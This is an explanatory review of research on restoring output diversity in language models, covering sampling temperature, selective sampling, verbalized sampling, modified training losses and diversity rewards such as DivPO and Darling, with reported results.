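In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) distinguish precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, from recall, the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. Raising the temperature always increases entropy but does not always increase recall. They prove that at very high temperatures, the fraction of all possible texts that make sense limits both. That fraction is tiny. A strong model put 90% of its next-token probability on about 0.03% of the vocabulary in solutions to programming contest problems, and on about 4% in stories.

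They then varied the temperature of Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2 on contest problems, measuring precision as pass@1 and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1. As the temperature rose, recall improved little or not at all, and then fell. This measure of recall also shrinks whenever first attempts get better, so it doesn't reflect variety alone. But they found the same pattern in stories using a different measure, and Yun and colleagues also found that output stayed narrow at high temperatures.

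### Sampling only where mistakes are unlikely

The opening sentence of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem could take many forms, but "So the cleats cost" has only one correct continuation. Ordinary sampling uses the same temperature at both points. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) proposes selective sampling, which uses a high temperature only where a classifier predicts that it is unlikely to cause an error.

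To train the classifier, they had the model finish a solution greedily, always taking the most probable token. They then tried other likely tokens at a given position and had the model finish greedily from each. The position's sampling risk is the accuracy of the greedy continuation minus the average accuracy after a sampled token. If the greedy solution is right and sampled tokens lead to the right answer 70% of the time, the risk is 0.3. A simple linear classifier learned to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activations.

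In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of mathematics problems, the researchers drew 25 samples per problem and counted distinct word sequences among the correct answers only. They plotted diversity against accuracy for a range of temperatures and compared the areas under the curves:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
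| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. The classifier adds almost no computation, but each model needs its own. The diversity measure also counts differences in wording, so some of the gain may come from the same solution phrased differently. Selective sampling makes high temperatures less harmful, but it can't bring back an answer that the model gives almost no probability.

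### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt can alter the model's output probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several answers and their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program can then pick one answer at random, either with equal chances or according to the stated probabilities. The method needs no retraining and no access to token probabilities, so anyone can use it with a commercial chatbot.

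Asking for probabilities can in principle restore variety even in the extreme case of a model that always gives its most probable reply. Asked for a favourite season, such a model always replies "autumn". Asked for four seasons with probabilities, it might reply "autumn 50%, spring 30%, summer 15%, winter 5%", and a program that draws from this list recovers the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's replies collapse to the most typical joke when it is asked for one joke, to a typical list when it is asked for a list, and to something like the distribution it learned in pretraining when it is asked for a distribution. They blame the collapse on typicality bias, which they also found in human ratings of equally correct answers.

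They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Semantic diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary prompts. People also rated pairs of outputs for how different they were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
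| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities mattered more.

According to an automatic judge, both kinds of list lowered the quality of poems somewhat, though less in larger models. Two more elaborate versions, in which the model reasons first or adds further batches of answers, improved quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, the models gave more of the correct answers and still made almost no errors.

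*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. It compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for as many answers as possible, using simple questions with many valid answers. After up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92% of the valid answers with Llama 8B and 93% with GPT-4o, compared with 89% and 78% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. Adding probabilities to the plain request helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. Listing several answers may therefore account for much of the benefit of verbalized sampling, at least on factual questions.

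A list also produces variety differently from repeated sampling, because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, as in West and Potts's lists of random numbers. Verbalized sampling suits a user who wants five ideas, but it is less convenient when each answer is long. Zhang and colleagues also found that quality drops when one reply contains too many answers.

### Protecting variety during imitation

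Verine and colleagues conclude that temperature works better on a model that has learned to cover many possibilities, and they change the loss to encourage this. One version multiplies the usual loss on each token by q^(1−α), where q is the model's current probability for that token. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training. With α = 1.4, a token with a probability of 0.01 counts 6.3 times as much as usual, and a token with a probability of 0.9 counts about as much as before.

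An ideal model minimizes this loss when q is proportional to p^(1/α), where p is the token's true frequency. It then learns the text's distribution at temperature 1.4. Unlike raising the temperature of a finished model, training this way gives no probability to tokens that writers never use, since p is zero for them.

In real models, this loss lowered precision. On story prompts, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model had 81% precision and 9% recall after ordinary training, compared with 54% and 12% after training with this loss. Another of the new losses raised the same model's recall to 13% without lowering precision, but in a larger Llama model it raised recall from 4% to 27% and lowered precision from 83% to 57%. Lowering the temperature afterwards can recover some precision. The new losses also made training less stable.

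Springer and colleagues separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. In annotation-anchored training, another language model labels passages of the pretraining text with short tags, such as topic, location and the people mentioned. The model being trained learns to write the tags before each passage. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning also have tags, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good answer that fits the tags while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes some tags, perhaps "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then a story to match.

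The researchers pretrained models of three sizes from scratch and measured the entropy of their stories with the eight labels described earlier:

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of those after ordinary SFT. At the largest model size, the two averages were 62.3% and 62.4%. An automatic rater also judged the stories better than those of the ordinary models at the same level of diversity.

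The method's main drawback is that it has to start in pretraining. When the researchers applied only the fine-tuning step to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, entropy reached just 7.06, so a developer cannot use it to repair an existing model. The models were also small, and none went through RLHF, which might narrow the choice of tags again.

### Rewarding variety

Several methods change preference training or reinforcement learning to give more weight to good answers that are unusual. Suppose a model gives eight answers to the favourite-season prompt: "autumn" three times, "fall" once, "spring" once, "Tuesday" twice and "blue" once. A reward model gives "autumn" and "fall" a score of 1, "spring" 0.8, and the absurd answers "Tuesday" and "blue" 0.1.

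In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues change only how DPO's training pairs are chosen. Their method, DivPO, separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones, then pairs the most unusual good answer with the most common bad one. Standard DPO might train on a pair with "autumn" as the better answer and "Tuesday" as the worse one, while DivPO would replace "autumn" with the more unusual "spring". According to *Diverse, not Short* (2025), which reimplements the method, Lanchantin and colleagues used log probability to measure how unusual an answer was.

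Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, build variety into the reward itself. Their method, Darling, has four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores each for quality.
2. A classifier groups answers with the same meaning, such as "autumn" and "fall".
3. Each answer's quality is multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it.
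4. The average of these products is subtracted from each one to give the advantages, and a version of GRPO updates the policy.

For the eight answers, the calculation gives:

| Answer | Copies | Quality | Others that differ | Product | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autumn or fall | 4 | 1.0 | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | +0.36 | +0.15 |
| spring | 1 | 0.8 | 7 of 7 | 0.80 | +0.16 | +0.38 |
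| Tuesday | 2 | 0.1 | 6 of 7 | 0.09 | −0.54 | −0.33 |
| blue | 1 | 0.1 | 7 of 7 | 0.10 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

"Spring" now has the largest advantage. "Blue" is just as unusual, but multiplying by its low quality leaves it almost no reward. "Autumn" still gets four updates for every one that "spring" gets, so its probability may keep growing for a while.

As an answer becomes more common, its reward falls. If the policy gives an answer with probability p, another sample differs from it with probability 1 − p, so the answer's expected reward is its quality times (1 − p). Without a KL penalty, training settles when this product is the same for every answer that remains. If the earlier rewards for the four seasons (1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0) are used as quality scores, the result is 53% "autumn", 41% "spring", 6% "summer" and no "winter", whereas maximising quality alone would leave only "autumn".

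Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through post-training, on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Ordinary GRPO also divides advantages by their standard deviation, a step that Darling leaves out, so the table shows both methods with and without it:

| Training | Preference for its chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) | Different answers (NoveltyBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
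| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| GRPO, with division | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO, without division | 52.6 | 2.28 |
| Darling, with division | 51.6 | 3.35 |
| Darling, without division | 55.2 | 5.49 |

Darling kept the starting model's variety, while GRPO lost more than half of it. Darling's advantage in quality is less clear, because leaving out the division accounts for more than half of its lead over ordinary GRPO on AlpacaEval. In competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Darling reached a pass@1 of 27% and a pass@128 of 61%, compared with 23% and 53% with GRPO.

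The measure of variety has to reflect differences in meaning. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the mathematics problem was.

One of their examples also suggests a drawback that the scores may not reflect. A user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it named three different shops in four answers, but each answer included several lines of explanation despite the user's request.

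### A bonus for unfamiliar text

Darling's chat experiments used a reward model but not PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, modify the PPO stage directly. They add a small network that predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just chosen. The larger the prediction error, the less familiar the text, and the larger the bonus:

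reward at each token = usual reward + η × prediction error

The bonus applies only when the policy picks a token other than its most probable one, which happens at about 20% of positions. The network keeps learning, so the bonus for a surprising phrase shrinks each time the policy repeats it.

The researchers trained four small models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons. For each post they drew ten summaries and measured the average similarity of their embeddings, so lower values mean more variety:

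| Model | Similarity: SFT | Similarity: RLHF | Similarity: with bonus | Reward: RLHF | Reward: with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The bonus did not lower the reward, but it recovered only 6–18% of the variety in meaning that RLHF had removed, compared with 8–51% of the variety measured by distinct word sequences. It therefore changed the wording more than the content, as might be expected of a reward based on single tokens. The reward scores could hide over-optimisation because they come from the same reward model that trained the policy. However, when the models were trained in a similar way on general instructions, GPT-4 also gave them higher marks on a separate set of questions.

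In this experiment, a larger KL penalty increased variety and lowered the reward, as theory predicts. Kirk and colleagues had found that a larger penalty reduced variety, so its effect seems to depend on the training set-up.

### Variety on request

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give either varied or consistent answers, depending on the prompt. During training, six copies of each prompt are labelled "You are role 1" through "You are role 6". Each answer receives a reward for quality, plus a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five. An answer gets the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Users who want variety add the role numbers, and users who want a consistent answer leave them out.

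Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. These are the results on three other tests, with variety measured by embeddings:

| Test | Variety before | Variety after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Research hypotheses | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for future papers | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
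| NoveltyBench, with reasoning on | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |

Variety roughly doubled on NoveltyBench and quality improved. With reasoning switched on, variety rose even more, but quality dropped sharply. On open-ended chat prompts with reasoning on, variety reached 0.91, which means an average similarity of 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. The two figures may come from different embedding models, but a similarity as low as 0.09 suggests that some answers no longer fit the question.

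The paper also reports that average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 63% to 73% with reasoning off. The model took those tests without role numbers, so the results show that training did not harm its ordinary answers but are weak evidence of the quality of the varied ones. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of the best, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night", including *The Midnight Library*, and not all of the books often appear on such lists.

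In the same paper's tests with reasoning off, DivPO produced more variety than Darling on open-ended chat prompts, whereas Li and colleagues found the reverse on NoveltyBench. The two studies used different starting models, training prompts and measures, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general. *PRISM* (2026, unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name) also trains a model to vary its answers on request. It reports that starting reinforcement learning from such a model preserved diversity in mathematics and programming.

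Researchers at language model companies worked on several of these methods: Meta on Darling, Baidu on the curiosity bonus and Apple on annotation-anchored training. Meta and Baidu have published their code, so other developers can use it in their own training.

### Can prompting recover what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without further training. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments tested different things, conclude that post-trained models retain much of their diversity and that prompting can bring it out.

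Karouzos and colleagues made only one change at inference, suppressing the reasoning of Olmo's Think models, and it recovered little variety on most tasks. This doesn't rule out other remedies, such as asking for several answers at once or requesting variety in the prompt, which they didn't try.

Zhang and colleagues measured diversity at different stages of training by giving 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models the opening lines of poems. The base model's diversity score was 45%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30% throughout. After DPO, the model therefore kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with about a quarter without it.

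These scores show that a post-trained model can produce more variety than repeated sampling shows. But they compare lists, in which a model can avoid repeating itself, with answers that the base model presumably gave separately. Reaching two-thirds of the diversity score also doesn't mean recovering two-thirds of the original distribution, since a model could reach that score with poems that its base model would rarely write.

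Other experiments support a position in between, that a different prompt can recover some but not all of the variety that seems lost. Removing the chat template restored some variety in Yun and colleagues' tests, as did asking for several stories at once in Springer and colleagues', though a gap to the base model remained. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, adding role numbers to the prompt of a model not trained with them gave much less variety than training with them, which raised semantic diversity by a further 77%.

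Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that prompting can also recover the right proportions, at least in an easy case. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with a probability for each, averaged ten replies, and compared the result with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was only 0.12, whereas ordinary prompts mostly produced California and Texas. Naming states is easy because the model can list every state and estimate how often people mention each one. For stories or opinions, there is no complete list to check the proportions against.
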